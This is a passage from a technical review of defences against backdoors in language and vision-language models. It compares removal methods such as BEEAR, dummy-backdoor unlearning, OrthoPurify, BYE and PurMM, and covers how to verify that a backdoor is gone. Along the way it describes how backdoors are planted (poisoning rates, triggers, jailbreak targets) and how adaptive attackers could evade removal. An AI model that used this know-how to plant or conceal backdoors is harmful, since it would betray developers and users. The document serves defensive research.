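| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.67% | 5.00% | −0.5% | −0.7% |

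No method that works without knowledge of the trigger was reliable on both models. CROW did well only on Gemma, where it also raised the share of harmful responses by 19.78 percentage points. The averages cover widely different results across attacks, with standard deviations above 40 points for clean fine-tuning.

The OSFT result is surprising because training on the known trigger should be an easy case. OSFT reduced the ASR to 1% or less for every insult and refusal backdoor, but left it between 84% and 91.5% for the code backdoors. The training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, whereas the code backdoors respond to programming requests. The models apparently learned to ignore the trigger in general instructions but not in programming requests. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has the same problem, because training on clean data from the wrong domain may never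 affect the part of the model that produces the backdoor behavior.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) made another comparison, on jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests. They used Llama-3.1-8B, with a random string, Shakespearean style and a question structure as triggers.

| Trigger | Undefended | Fine-tuning on refusals | Pruning | CROW | BEEAR |
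|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 74.75% | 75.76% | 8.08% |
| Style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 91.92% | 90.91% | 58.59% |
| Structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 70.71% | 76.77% | 16.16% |

CROW had almost no effect here, but the comparison may understate its effectiveness because Iwahana and colleagues ran it at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a tenth of the rate in the original tests. BEEAR removed the backdoors more effectively, but in the random-string case it reduced the model's MT-Bench score from 5.30 to 1.59. Zeng and colleagues had reported no such damage, and they stopped training once the score settled, so different settings may explain part of the gap. A defender can at least detect this kind of failure without knowing the trigger, by measuring the model's helpfulness.

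### When unlearning one backdoor suppresses others

Unlearning a known backdoor can also weaken others in the same model, as Bouger and colleagues found in the experiments described in the previous section. Their eight backdoors fall into four classes:

| Class | Behaviours | How they measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Language switching | Continues in French; continues in German | A language-identification program |
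| Sentiment | Describes something positive; describes something negative | A sentiment classifier |
| Fixed sentence | "MY NAME IS BOB"; "MY NAME IS ALICE" | An exact match |
| Letter case | Writes in capitals; writes in lower case | A check of the letters |

The triggers consist of unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The researchers planted all eight backdoors in two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models by continuing their pretraining for 50 steps on educational web text. In each batch, 1% of the texts contained each trigger. Two Gaperon models already contained French and German triggers from their original pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six. The models ranged from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors, mostly the letter-case ones, did not work properly in every model.

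Each removal took 20 training steps. A control run on text without triggers left the attack success rates unchanged, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the language-switching and letter-case backdoors influenced each other. The fixed-sentence backdoors remained after other kinds were removed, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of those other backdoors. The two fixed-sentence backdoors didn't affect each other equally either. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does.

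The model may have learned to ignore strings of strange words, since the triggers all look alike. This can't be the full explanation, because the backdoors that produce fixed sentences had the same kind of trigger and remained. In a small test, ten owl emojis replaced the words that trigger positive text. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one.

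#### Comparing the changes inside the model

To test their idea that a removal spreads when two backdoors require similar changes, Bouger and colleagues looked at each attention head and each small network. They measured how much its output on a set of triggered texts changes during a removal, using the cosine distance. This gives every removal a profile with one number per component. The cross activation shift distance (CASD) adds up the differences between two profiles:

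$$
\text{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|
$$

where $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average change in component $\ell$ during removal $i$. Suppose a model has three components and that removing the French backdoor directly changes their outputs on French-triggered text by 0.40, 0.05 and 0.30. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25, the CASD is 0.15. If removing "BOB" changes them by 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04, the CASD is 0.64, and the French backdoor is more likely to survive. (These numbers are invented.)

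In the real Llama model, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor ended with a CASD below 300. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed high until this distance reached a critical point, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was about 0.9 across the Qwen3 and Llama models and about 0.7 for the Gaperon models.

These correlations probably overstate how well CASD predicts a successful removal. Each point is one step of a training run, and both numbers tend to fall as a successful run proceeds, so points from the same run are not independent evidence. Using Euclidean instead of cosine distance also lowered the correlation for the larger Qwen3 model from 0.904 to 0.725. CASD compares only the size of each change, so two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions would have a distance of zero.

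The bigger limitation for a defender is that CASD can be computed only with triggered texts and after the backdoor has been removed. A defender can therefore use it to explain why a known backdoor disappeared, but not to check whether an unknown one has.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could use this effect by planting known backdoors during pretraining and removing them later, in the hope that any hidden ones disappear too. Someone who receives a finished model could also plant known backdoors and then remove them.

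They did not test either version from start to finish. The experiments on the Gaperon models come closest to such a test. The researchers planted the lower-case backdoor long after the language backdoors, and removing it also reduced the ASR of the language backdoors, so a removal can affect backdoors from an earlier stage of training. But the researchers knew every trigger and could see which removals worked, whereas a defender would have to choose what to plant without that information.

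The training that planted the eight backdoors also lowered the larger Qwen3 model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 74.7 to 70.0, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost less than one point. Bouger and colleagues attribute such losses to the additional web text, not to the backdoors, but a defender who copied the procedure would still see them.

#### A direct test

Iwahana and colleagues tested the idea on jailbreak backdoors. They started with models that contained one backdoor and treated its trigger as unknown. They planted a second backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" by training on 200 harmful requests with harmful answers and on refusals of requests that lacked the trigger. Then they trained the models to refuse 200 requests containing "BadMagic". The whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one GPU. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of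 the unknown trigger before and after the procedure.

| Unknown trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% → 1.01% | 84.85% → 1.01% | 77.78% → 0.00% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% → 7.07% | 87.88% → 3.03% | 86.87% → 1.01% |
| Question structure | 77.78% → 2.02% | 74.75% → 1.01% | 54.55% → 0.00% |

Helpfulness stayed about the same for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's MT-Bench score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1. The attack success rates come from single runs with 99 prompts, with refusals identified using a list of keywords.

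The "BadMagic" procedure worked much better than fine-tuning on refusals alone, which left an ASR of up to 87.88% on Llama. The tests don't show whether the planting step is necessary. One could test this by training the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without planting that backdoor first. This matters because some of the backdoored models already responded to triggers that nobody had planted. When biblical style was the second trigger, its ASR was between 71% and 86% before it was planted.

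Iwahana and colleagues explain the transfer by comparing the average change in activations that each trigger causes. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Unlike CASD, cosine similarity accounts for the direction of each change.

#### When the planted backdoor has a different target

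All of this assumes the defender knows what kind of behaviour to expect. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes the model insult the user and then removed it, the jailbreak backdoor largely survived. Its ASR fell from 79.80% to 61.62% on Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% on Qwen, but rose slightly on Mistral, from 82.83% to 83.84%.

Transfer between different behaviours failed here, but it worked between language switching and letter case in Bouger and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different models, triggers and amounts of training, any of which could explain the different results. Bouger and colleagues also found that transfer was stronger with a higher learning rate and a larger share of triggered texts, so more intensive removal might transfer to more behaviours.

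An attacker who expects this defence could choose a target unlike anything a defender is likely to plant. A fixed-sentence target already resists most removals, and an attacker could also deliberately train a backdoor to affect the activations differently from common backdoors. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but neither team tested it. The same weakness could affect other methods that rely on known backdoors resembling the hidden one. *Plato's Form* (2026), for example, builds a prototype from pairs of clean and backdoored models and suppresses only the parts of a suspect model that match it. It reports better results than six other defences, including against adaptive attacks, but the method would suppress little of a backdoor that doesn't resemble the prototype.

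A defender can plant several backdoors with different targets and remove them together, as Iwahana and colleagues suggest. This covers more possible targets but takes more computation and may make the model less helpful. It makes most sense when the defender fears a specific kind of behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests, and can plant a backdoor that closely imitates it.

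## Cleaning generative models that take images

Models such as LLaVA combine an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about pictures. A backdoor can come from either part or from the training that connects them.

In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the encoder is a CLIP vision transformer that divides a picture into a 24-by-24 grid of tiles and outputs a vector for each tile. A connector, here a small two-layer network, converts these 576 vectors into the form of the language model's token embeddings. The language model takes them as input together with the user's question and generates an answer one token at a time. Qwen3-VL's connector also merges the picture's vectors into fewer ones and feeds visual information into some of the language model's inner layers.

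For a picture $I$, a question $x$ and a correct answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t}\log p\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,I\big)
$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Developers often leave the encoder frozen and train only the connector and the language model.

### Where the backdoor can sit

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on such models, compares the results when an attacker trains different parts of LLaVA-1.5. The trigger was a small patch, and the poisoning rate was 5%. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for five target behaviours.

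| Part trained | Refuses to answer | Adds the attacker's text | Obeys harmful requests | Swaps one concept for another | Describes a different picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and connector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| Everything | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

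The connector alone can also contain a backdoor. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by training only the connector on 3,000 examples, with attack success rates of 82% to 100%. A defender therefore can't infer which part contains a backdoor from what the backdoor does.

### BadVision, a backdoor that spreads with the encoder

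*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, an attack that changes only the image encoder. A trigger, which is a faint pattern over the whole picture, makes the encoder produce almost the same vectors as it would for a picture the attacker has chosen. The unmodified language model then describes the attacker's picture and answers further questions about it consistently. In one example, given a scene with a red traffic light, LLaVA advised a driver to slow down. With the trigger added, it described a clear road and advised the driver to keep going.

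Liu and Zhang tested the attack on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which use different encoders, and the ASR was at least 98% on all five datasets. When they moved the poisoned encoder from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA to the 13-billion-parameter version, the ASR was 100% without further backdoor training. On clean pictures, the poisoned CLIP encoder's vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the original encoder's, so a developer would notice little difference.

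Fine-tuning the encoder does not reliably help. After three passes over 30,000 clean images, the average attack success rate (ASR) was still 94.17%. *BackdoorVLM* reports a much lower ASR for BadVision, 52.7%, probably because the benchmark used one standard trigger for every attack in that comparison, whereas the original attack optimises its own trigger.

### Why repairing the encoder may not be enough

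If a developer claims to have used a public encoder unchanged, the defender can compare its weights with the official release and restore the official ones if they differ. This would remove BadVision without any training. It is less useful if the developer adapted the encoder for a legitimate reason, because the weights will then differ even without a backdoor.

The repair methods for CLIP don't directly apply to these systems. A contrastive loss compares one vector per picture with one vector per caption, but LLaVA has no caption encoder. LLaVA also uses the image encoder's hidden states, which can contain more than 40,000 numbers, whereas CLIP's shared vector has about 512. A defender could reattach CLIP's text encoder and run CleanCLIP, but this would train the shared vector and change the hidden states only as a side effect.

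PAR would cause another problem because it moves picture vectors far from their old positions. CLIP's text encoder can adjust to this change, but a frozen connector can't, so the defender would probably have to retrain the connector. GARD, which reduced BadVision's ASR to below 1% in CLIP classification, looks more suitable because it keeps clean vectors near their old positions. Its loss would still have to cover the hidden states that the language model takes as input.

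Cleaning the image encoder, even perfectly, doesn't remove a backdoor in the connector or the language model. A clean encoder still encodes a trigger patch along with the rest of the image, and the later parts can react to it. Triggers in the user's question don't pass through the image encoder.

Those text triggers are also the strongest at low poisoning rates. *BackdoorVLM* compares twelve attacks on two models, with about 1% of the training data poisoned. The table shows the ASR for a trigger word, a patch and an overlay that covers the whole image.

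| Target behaviour | LLaVA-1.5: word | Patch | Overlay | Qwen2.5-VL: word | Patch | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 5.2% | 64.3% |
| Adds the attacker's text | 100.0% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| Obeys harmful requests | 99.7% | 32.3% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 37.2% | 69.0% |
| Swaps one concept for another | 73.0% | 17.1% | 70.2% | 77.5% | 19.9% | 36.3% |
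| Describes a different picture | 98.4% | 0.6% | 93.8% | 99.0% | 3.0% | 72.2% |

The patch is weak here mainly because so little of the data is poisoned. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the patch made LLaVA refuse to answer more than 99% of the time.

Some attacks train the model on a trigger that combines a word and an image pattern. When the backdoor was meant to make the model refuse, the word alone triggered it at least 99.8% of the time, and the image pattern alone never did. Erasing the image pattern would therefore not stop such an attack.

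### Removing hijacked directions

Yang and colleagues' method, OrthoPurify, edits the weights directly. The defender needs the suspect weights $W_{\text{bd}}$, the pretrained weights $W_{\text{pre}}$ from before the suspect fine-tuning, and a few clean examples (64 in the main tests).

For each weight matrix, the defender computes the update $\Delta W=W_{\text{bd}}-W_{\text{pre}}$. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits it into simple parts:

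$$
\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}
$$

Each part detects a direction $v_i$ in the layer's input and adds $u_i$ to its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. The strongest parts describe most of what fine-tuning taught the layer. The method then has four steps:

1. Take the ten strongest input directions of the suspect update as the columns of a matrix $V_{\text{bd}}$.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained weights on the clean examples for eight steps, and take the ten strongest directions of that update as $V_{\text{pb}}$.
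3. Compare the two sets by their principal angles $\theta_i$. An angle near 0° belongs to a direction that both updates share, and one near 90° to a direction that only the suspect update uses.
4. Collect the directions with an angle above 50° and remove them from the suspect update.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$$
V_{\text{bd}}^{\top}V_{\text{pb}}=P\,\operatorname{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^{\top},\qquad
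D=V_{\text{bd}}P_{:,\,\theta_i>50^\circ},\qquad
W_{\text{pur}}=W_{\text{bd}}-\Delta W\,D D^{\top}
$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are rotations that line the two sets up as closely as possible. The columns of $D$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so $W_{\text{pur}}D=W_{\text{pre}}D$. The repaired layer responds to the removed directions exactly as it did before fine-tuning, and to anything perpendicular to them as the suspect layer does.

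Suppose a layer has three inputs and the defender compares two directions. Clean training changes the response to inputs 1 and 2, and the suspect training changed the response to inputs 1 and 3. The angles are 0° and 90°, and $D$ is the third input, so the method resets the third column of the weight matrix to its pretrained values.

Eight steps are far too few to train a good model, but the method needs only the directions of a clean update, not its size. After two steps, the directions it found already had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

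#### What the angles show

Yang and colleagues argue that a backdoor takes over a few directions that would otherwise serve the task. When they compared five directions per update, each of six attacks had one direction at an angle of more than 70°, while most of the others were below 30°. Removing such directions eliminated the backdoor. Keeping only those directions gave a low attack success rate, so the backdoor also relies on the rest of the update.

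With a threshold of 50°, the method removed three to seven of ten directions. It also found directions to remove in models that had never been poisoned, so a large angle is weak evidence of a backdoor, and the method can't serve as a detector. The choice of directions still matters, because removing the same number at random left average ASRs of 37% to 71%.

#### Results and costs

OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks, each tested on 512 images. The table gives the ASR for two other methods on image captioning. TrojVLM and VLOOD, two attacks designed for these models, insert the target phrase into an otherwise normal caption.

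| Attack | LLaVA-1.5: undefended | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Qwen3-VL: undefended | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.41% | 98.44% | 0.59% | 99.80% | 58.98% | 96.88% |
| Overlay | 97.85% | 93.16% | 86.91% | 95.70% | 19.34% | 55.08% |
| Warp | 98.63% | 96.29% | 52.34% | 99.80% | 4.88% | 1.17% |
| Hidden per-image pattern | 98.44% | 83.59% | 16.99% | 99.41% | 36.91% | 16.02% |
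| TrojVLM | 100.00% | 96.09% | 3.71% | 100.00% | 96.09% | 70.31% |
| VLOOD | 81.64% | 28.32% | 0.78% | 99.80% | 91.02% | 22.66% |

The method took 46 seconds on one GPU, while clean fine-tuning took about 25 minutes on two. It also worked when the attacker had trained the encoder and connector together, or the whole LLaVA model. Against BadVision, it cut the ASR from 96.88% to 6.84%, compared with 2.73% for a clean model. A defender who has the official encoder could presumably do slightly better by restoring it.

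Cleaning usually preserved performance on clean pictures, but the question-answering score of a LLaVA model that had never been poisoned fell from 71.03 to 66.93. The source of the clean examples also matters. With pictures from a different collection, one backdoored model's CIDEr score, which measures overlap with human-written captions and can exceed 100, fell from 121.48 to 111.80. Examples from the original collection raised it to 125.85. The ASR was 0% in both cases.

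An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor to stay close to the directions of clean training. At the default threshold of 50°, such a backdoor kept an ASR of 91% to 96%. A threshold of 20° reduced the ASR to 0% at every attack strength, but in some cases it also reduced the caption score by six to nine points. Yang and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold if the defender suspects such an attack. Since a defender can't measure the ASR, it seems safer to start with the lowest threshold that keeps clean performance acceptable.

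All the triggers in these tests were in the image, and the attacker had usually trained only the connector. The method could in principle remove a text trigger from a fully fine-tuned model, because it treats every weight matrix in the same way, but this needs testing. It can't remove a backdoor that was already in the pretrained weights, because it restores the behaviour of those weights.

### Filtering the data during fine-tuning

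A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data can try to remove the poison instead. Believe Your Eyes, or BYE, by Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, needs no clean data. The company first fine-tunes the model on everything, poison included. It then runs the model on each training example and records how the first token of the answer distributes its attention over the picture. For attention weights $A_t$ on $T$ image tokens, the entropy is

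$$
H=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\log A_t
$$

A patch trigger concentrates the model's attention on itself, which lowers the entropy of attention over the image tokens. For LLaVA's 576 image tokens, the entropy is 6.36 when attention is spread evenly over all of them and 1.39 when it is spread evenly over only four. BYE selects the layers in which entropy separates the training examples clearly into two groups, averages each example's entropy over those layers, removes the low-entropy group and fine-tunes the model again on the rest.

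With a black square as the trigger and 10% of the data poisoned, BYE left an ASR of at most 1.40% on LLaVA-1.5 and between 6.87% and 12.40% on InternVL2.5. Clean performance fell by about two points at most. InternVL2.5 still had an ASR of 7.18% on a set of satellite pictures, which is hard to explain because the filter missed only about two of 1,000 poisoned examples.

The method depends on the trigger being small. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) points out that a model may spread its attention widely to recognise an overlay, so the entropy needn't fall. Its filter compares how much attention goes to the system instructions, the picture and the user's text. A trigger upsets this balance in a few attention heads, even if it covers the whole picture or is in the text.

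### Erasing image tokens at test time

A defender who can't retrain the model or edit its weights may still be able to intervene in each query. In *PurMM* (2026), Jiang, Liang and colleagues remove the parts of the picture that attract suspicious attention:

1. Run the model on the picture and question, and measure the average attention that each image token receives in each layer.
2. In every layer, group the image tokens by attention and mark the group that receives the most.
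3. Keep only the marked tokens that lie on or next to a token marked in the deeper half of the layers, where triggers have most of their effect.
4. Set the vectors of these tokens to zero and generate the answer again.

| Model | Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean score before | Clean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | ScienceQA | 99.55% | 0.84% | 87.26 | 84.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | IconQA | 84.40% | 4.04% | 82.30 | 80.07 |
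| LLaVA-1.5 | Flickr30k | 83.00% | 5.40% | 71.23 | 66.22 |
| InternVL2.5 | ScienceQA | 97.47% | 8.53% | 97.92 | 90.33 |
| InternVL2.5 | IconQA | 93.07% | 31.52% | 97.21 | 93.94 |
| InternVL2.5 | Flickr30k | 85.50% | 27.30% | 47.84 | 46.19 |

Clean scores fall because some group of tokens receives the most attention in any picture, so PurMM erases part of clean pictures too. The tests also measured accuracy on triggered questions, which ASR doesn't show. LLaVA answered 83.94% of the triggered ScienceQA questions correctly, almost the same as without the trigger. On IconQA, a gap of more than seven points remained.

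PurMM assumes that the trigger is small and local, on the grounds that such triggers are more effective than image-wide ones. In the benchmark results above, image-wide triggers were more effective at a 1% poisoning rate. The form of the target also affects how well PurMM works. When Yang and colleagues ran it on LLaVA-1.5, it stopped the patch attack completely but left TrojVLM with an ASR of 50.0%. It also raised the time per query from about 1.5 to 4.7 seconds.

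CleanSight, from *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), erases tokens only if it first detects an abnormal balance of attention between image and text. In the same comparison, TrojVLM had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11.7% against CleanSight, which took 2.2 seconds per query.

Test-time erasure can also lead to a permanent repair. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models that generate text by gradually filling in masked tokens. The defender hides the most influential image tokens, has the backdoored model answer the training questions, and replaces the poisoned answers in the training data with these new ones. This requires the training set but no other data or model.

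### Which models the tests cover

Qwen3-VL, released in 2025, is the newest open model in these tests. LLaVA-1.5, the most common test model, dates from 2023.

| Method | What the defender needs | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| OrthoPurify | Pretrained weights and a few clean examples | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL |
| BYE | The training data | LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2.5 |
| TCAP | The training data | InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen3-VL |
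| PurMM | Access to the model's attention at every query | LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2.5 |
| CleanSight | Access to the model's attention at every query | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL |

How well a method works depends on the model, at least for those that rely on attention. BYE and PurMM both left more of the backdoor in InternVL2.5 than in the older LLaVA-1.5, and Liu and colleagues report that BYE also does worse on recent models such as Qwen3-VL.

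## Checking whether the backdoor is gone

A defender who knows the trigger, or has reconstructed one, can check a cleaned model in six steps:

1. Measure the attack success rate (ASR) with that trigger, on inputs from outside the target class.
2. Measure the same rate on a comparable model that never had the backdoor.
3. Repeat both measurements with top-k ASR, the share of triggered inputs for which the target is among the model's first k answers.
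4. Run every test input with and without the trigger, and count how often the prediction changes to any other class.
5. Measure clean accuracy on several tasks, including retrieval for a CLIP model.
6. Measure how far the trigger moves the model's vectors, and compare this distance with the one in a clean model.

A model that clearly fails an early step needs more cleaning, and the later steps can wait. Only the fifth step works without a trigger.

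### What a pass on each step shows

A low ASR shows that this trigger no longer produces this target on the inputs tested. If the defender tested a reconstructed trigger, the real one may still work. A small test can also miss a trigger that still works occasionally. If the trigger fails in all $n$ trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is about $3/n$. That bound is 0.006% for the 49,950 ImageNet photographs outside the target class, 3% for 100 prompts, and about one in six for the 17 coding tasks on which Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR.

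A clean model shows how much the trigger lowers accuracy without a backdoor. Chapagain and colleagues retrained LLaMA-2 on clean film reviews. It classified 96.12% of reviews correctly when they contained rare trigger words, but only 78.99% when a program had rewritten them into the trigger's sentence structure. A cleaned model with 79% accuracy on triggered reviews would therefore pass if the trigger was the sentence structure, but fail if it was the rare words. A defender without a clean model can at least test a harmless change of the same kind, such as a different patch of the same size.

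Top-k ASR can reveal a backdoor that has become weaker but still moves the target up the ranking. In *CleanerCLIP*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a poisoned CLIP model on clean pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss. A hidden trigger pattern specific to each image then made the target the first choice for only 3.82% of pictures, but put it among the first three for 13.67% and among the first ten for 37.14%. A model passes this test if the target ranks about where it would in a clean model, but the trigger could still favour another class.

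The fourth step covers that case, which includes trigger shifting. Write $\hat y(x)$ for the predicted class of input $x$ and $x^t$ for the same input with the trigger. The share of predictions that the trigger changes is

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x_i)\neq\hat y(x_i^t)\big]
$$

Chapagain and colleagues instead compare the model's accuracy on triggered inputs with a retrained model's. Their measure can miss a trigger that corrects as many predictions as it spoils, whereas the share of changed predictions described above counts both. That share also needs a clean model for comparison, because almost any alteration to an input changes some predictions. After Singh and colleagues ran PAR on a ResNet-50 model backdoored with a warp trigger, the ASR was 0.0%, but the model ranked a correct caption first for 45.3% of clean COCO pictures and only 24.7% of warped ones. They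 give no figure for a model that was never poisoned, so the warp itself may cause some of this drop.

Good accuracy on clean inputs is not evidence that the backdoor is gone. When Wang, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a BadCLIP model with the contrastive loss alone, its clean accuracy rose from 60.58% to 62.66%, but the trigger still worked almost every time. Measuring clean accuracy can detect damage from the cleaning, but testing one task isn't enough. On a poisoned SigLIP model, a relative of CLIP with a different loss, Singh and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy of 69.3% after PAR and 68.4% after CleanCLIP, but retrieval scores of 72.7% and 79.9% respectively. PAR did slightly better on ImageNet but much more harm to retrieval.

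The defender should also measure ASR on several tasks. In Wang, Cai and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/32, PAR lowered BadCLIP's ASR to 19.59% in classification, but it was still 99.34% in retrieval. ASR can also be lower in retrieval than in classification. After plain fine-tuning, an ordinary patch worked 44.09% of the time in classification and 1.76% in retrieval, though it was already weaker in retrieval before fine-tuning.

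If the trigger moves the vectors no further than it would in a clean model, the encoder largely ignores it, whatever the target. A larger distance is harder to interpret, because the backdoor may no longer work. After GARD, the average cosine similarity between clean pictures and their triggered copies was 0.993 for BadCLIP and 0.817 for BadVision, yet both ASRs were below 1%. Bansal and colleagues report the squared distance, which was 0.57 after CleanCLIP. That corresponds to about 0.75 in the unsquared distance that Wang, Cai and colleagues report. This step covers only the encoder, so it would miss a backdoor elsewhere, such as in the small prompt network that CLIP-Inspector examines.

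### Why published figures disagree

Four teams planted a patch backdoor in the public ResNet-50 CLIP model and then ran CleanCLIP on it. Three of them also tested BadCLIP. The first two rows show the attack success rate (ASR) before and after cleaning.

| | Xun and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Bansal and colleagues | Wang, Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.28% → 1.88% | 99.2% → 14.5% | 94.6% → 17% | 99.47% → 21.95% |
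| BadCLIP | 99.27% → 69.87% | 98.8% → 40.1% | – | 99.38% → 19.97% |
| Clean accuracy after cleaning (patch) | 52.62% | 53.0% | 57% | 52.74% |
| Poisoned pairs (patch) | 1,500 of 500,000 | 2,000 of 400,000 | 1,500 of 500,000 | 1,500 of 500,000 |
| Poisoning: passes, learning rate (patch) | 5, $10^{-6}$ | 5, $10^{-5}$ | 5, $10^{-6}$ | 10, $10^{-6}$ |
| Clean pairs | 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
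| Cleaning: passes, batch size | 10, 64 | 5, 256 | 10, 64 | 10, 64 |
| Cleaning: learning rate | $4.5\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $4.5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Cleaning updates (approximate) | 78,000 | 4,900 | 39,000 | 78,000 |

For Bansal and colleagues, the passes and batch size for cleaning are those of their standard set-up.

The first and last columns are the most puzzling. Xun and colleagues found the patch easy to remove and BadCLIP very hard, while Wang, Cai and colleagues found the two about equally hard. Both teams used the same number of clean pairs and passes, the same batch size and the same learning rate, so most of the difference must come from the poisoned models or from details outside the table. Wang, Cai and colleagues poisoned their patch model for twice as many passes, and its ASR before cleaning was higher. This could explain why more of their patch backdoor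 remained, but not why their BadCLIP backdoor was so much easier to remove. They also used a plain yellow patch in a fixed corner, whereas Bansal and colleagues and Singh and colleagues put random noise in random places, and their BadCLIP target was "mushroom" instead of "banana".

Singh and colleagues provide the best evidence that the cleaning settings matter. They ran CleanCLIP on the poisoned ResNet-50 model that BadCLIP's developers had released. The developers had reported an ASR of 89.6% and a clean accuracy of 54.0% after CleanCLIP. With their own settings, Singh and colleagues got an ASR of 40.1% and a clean accuracy of 53.8%. The backdoor was the same and the accuracy almost the same, so the difference of nearly 50 points in ASR came from the settings, and perhaps from the choice of clean pairs.

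Bansal and colleagues got their figure with much gentler cleaning, which kept clean accuracy at 57%. CleanCLIP would probably have removed more of the patch backdoor if they had accepted a clean accuracy of 53%, as the other three teams did. Two methods can only be compared at similar clean accuracy and on the same poisoned model.

Even a comparison within one paper may use settings that favour one method. When Wang, Cai and colleagues ran PAR, they used a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and batches of 64, whereas its developers started at $3\times10^{-5}$ with batches of 2,048. PAR relies on large early updates to move the model out of its poisoned state, so these settings may well have weakened it.

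### Every method on the same 20,000 pictures

In the main tests, GARD used far less clean data than the other methods. Wang, Cai and colleagues therefore reran the other methods on ViT-B/32 with GARD's data, 20 ImageNet pictures from each of 1,000 classes. Each cell gives the ASR with the method's usual data, then with the 20,000 pictures. The usual data were 500,000 web pairs for the first three methods and 50,000 ImageNet pictures for InverTune.

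| Attack | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 44.09% → 99.73% | 31.46% → 99.79% | 41.16% → 97.95% | 6.10% → 7.91% | 0.10% |
| Overlay | 75.71% → 90.11% | 0.12% → 33.40% | 0.08% → 0.11% | 1.98% → 2.59% | 0.01% |
| Wave pattern | 22.81% → 93.22% | 7.96% → 90.95% | 43.16% → 80.07% | 9.91% → 9.63% | 0.88% |
| BadEncoder | 0.12% → 5.01% | 0.04% → 1.01% | 0.07% → 25.71% | 0.49% → 7.12% | 0.05% |
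| BadCLIP | 89.61% → 99.91% | 77.48% → 99.92% | 19.59% → 99.86% | 4.70% → 4.19% | 0.82% |
| BadVision | 38.14% → 82.89% | 18.35% → 80.79% | 11.81% → 77.71% | 55.70% → 52.16% | 0.63% |

Plain fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and PAR all left ASRs above 77% on the patch, BadCLIP and BadVision. InverTune hardly changed.

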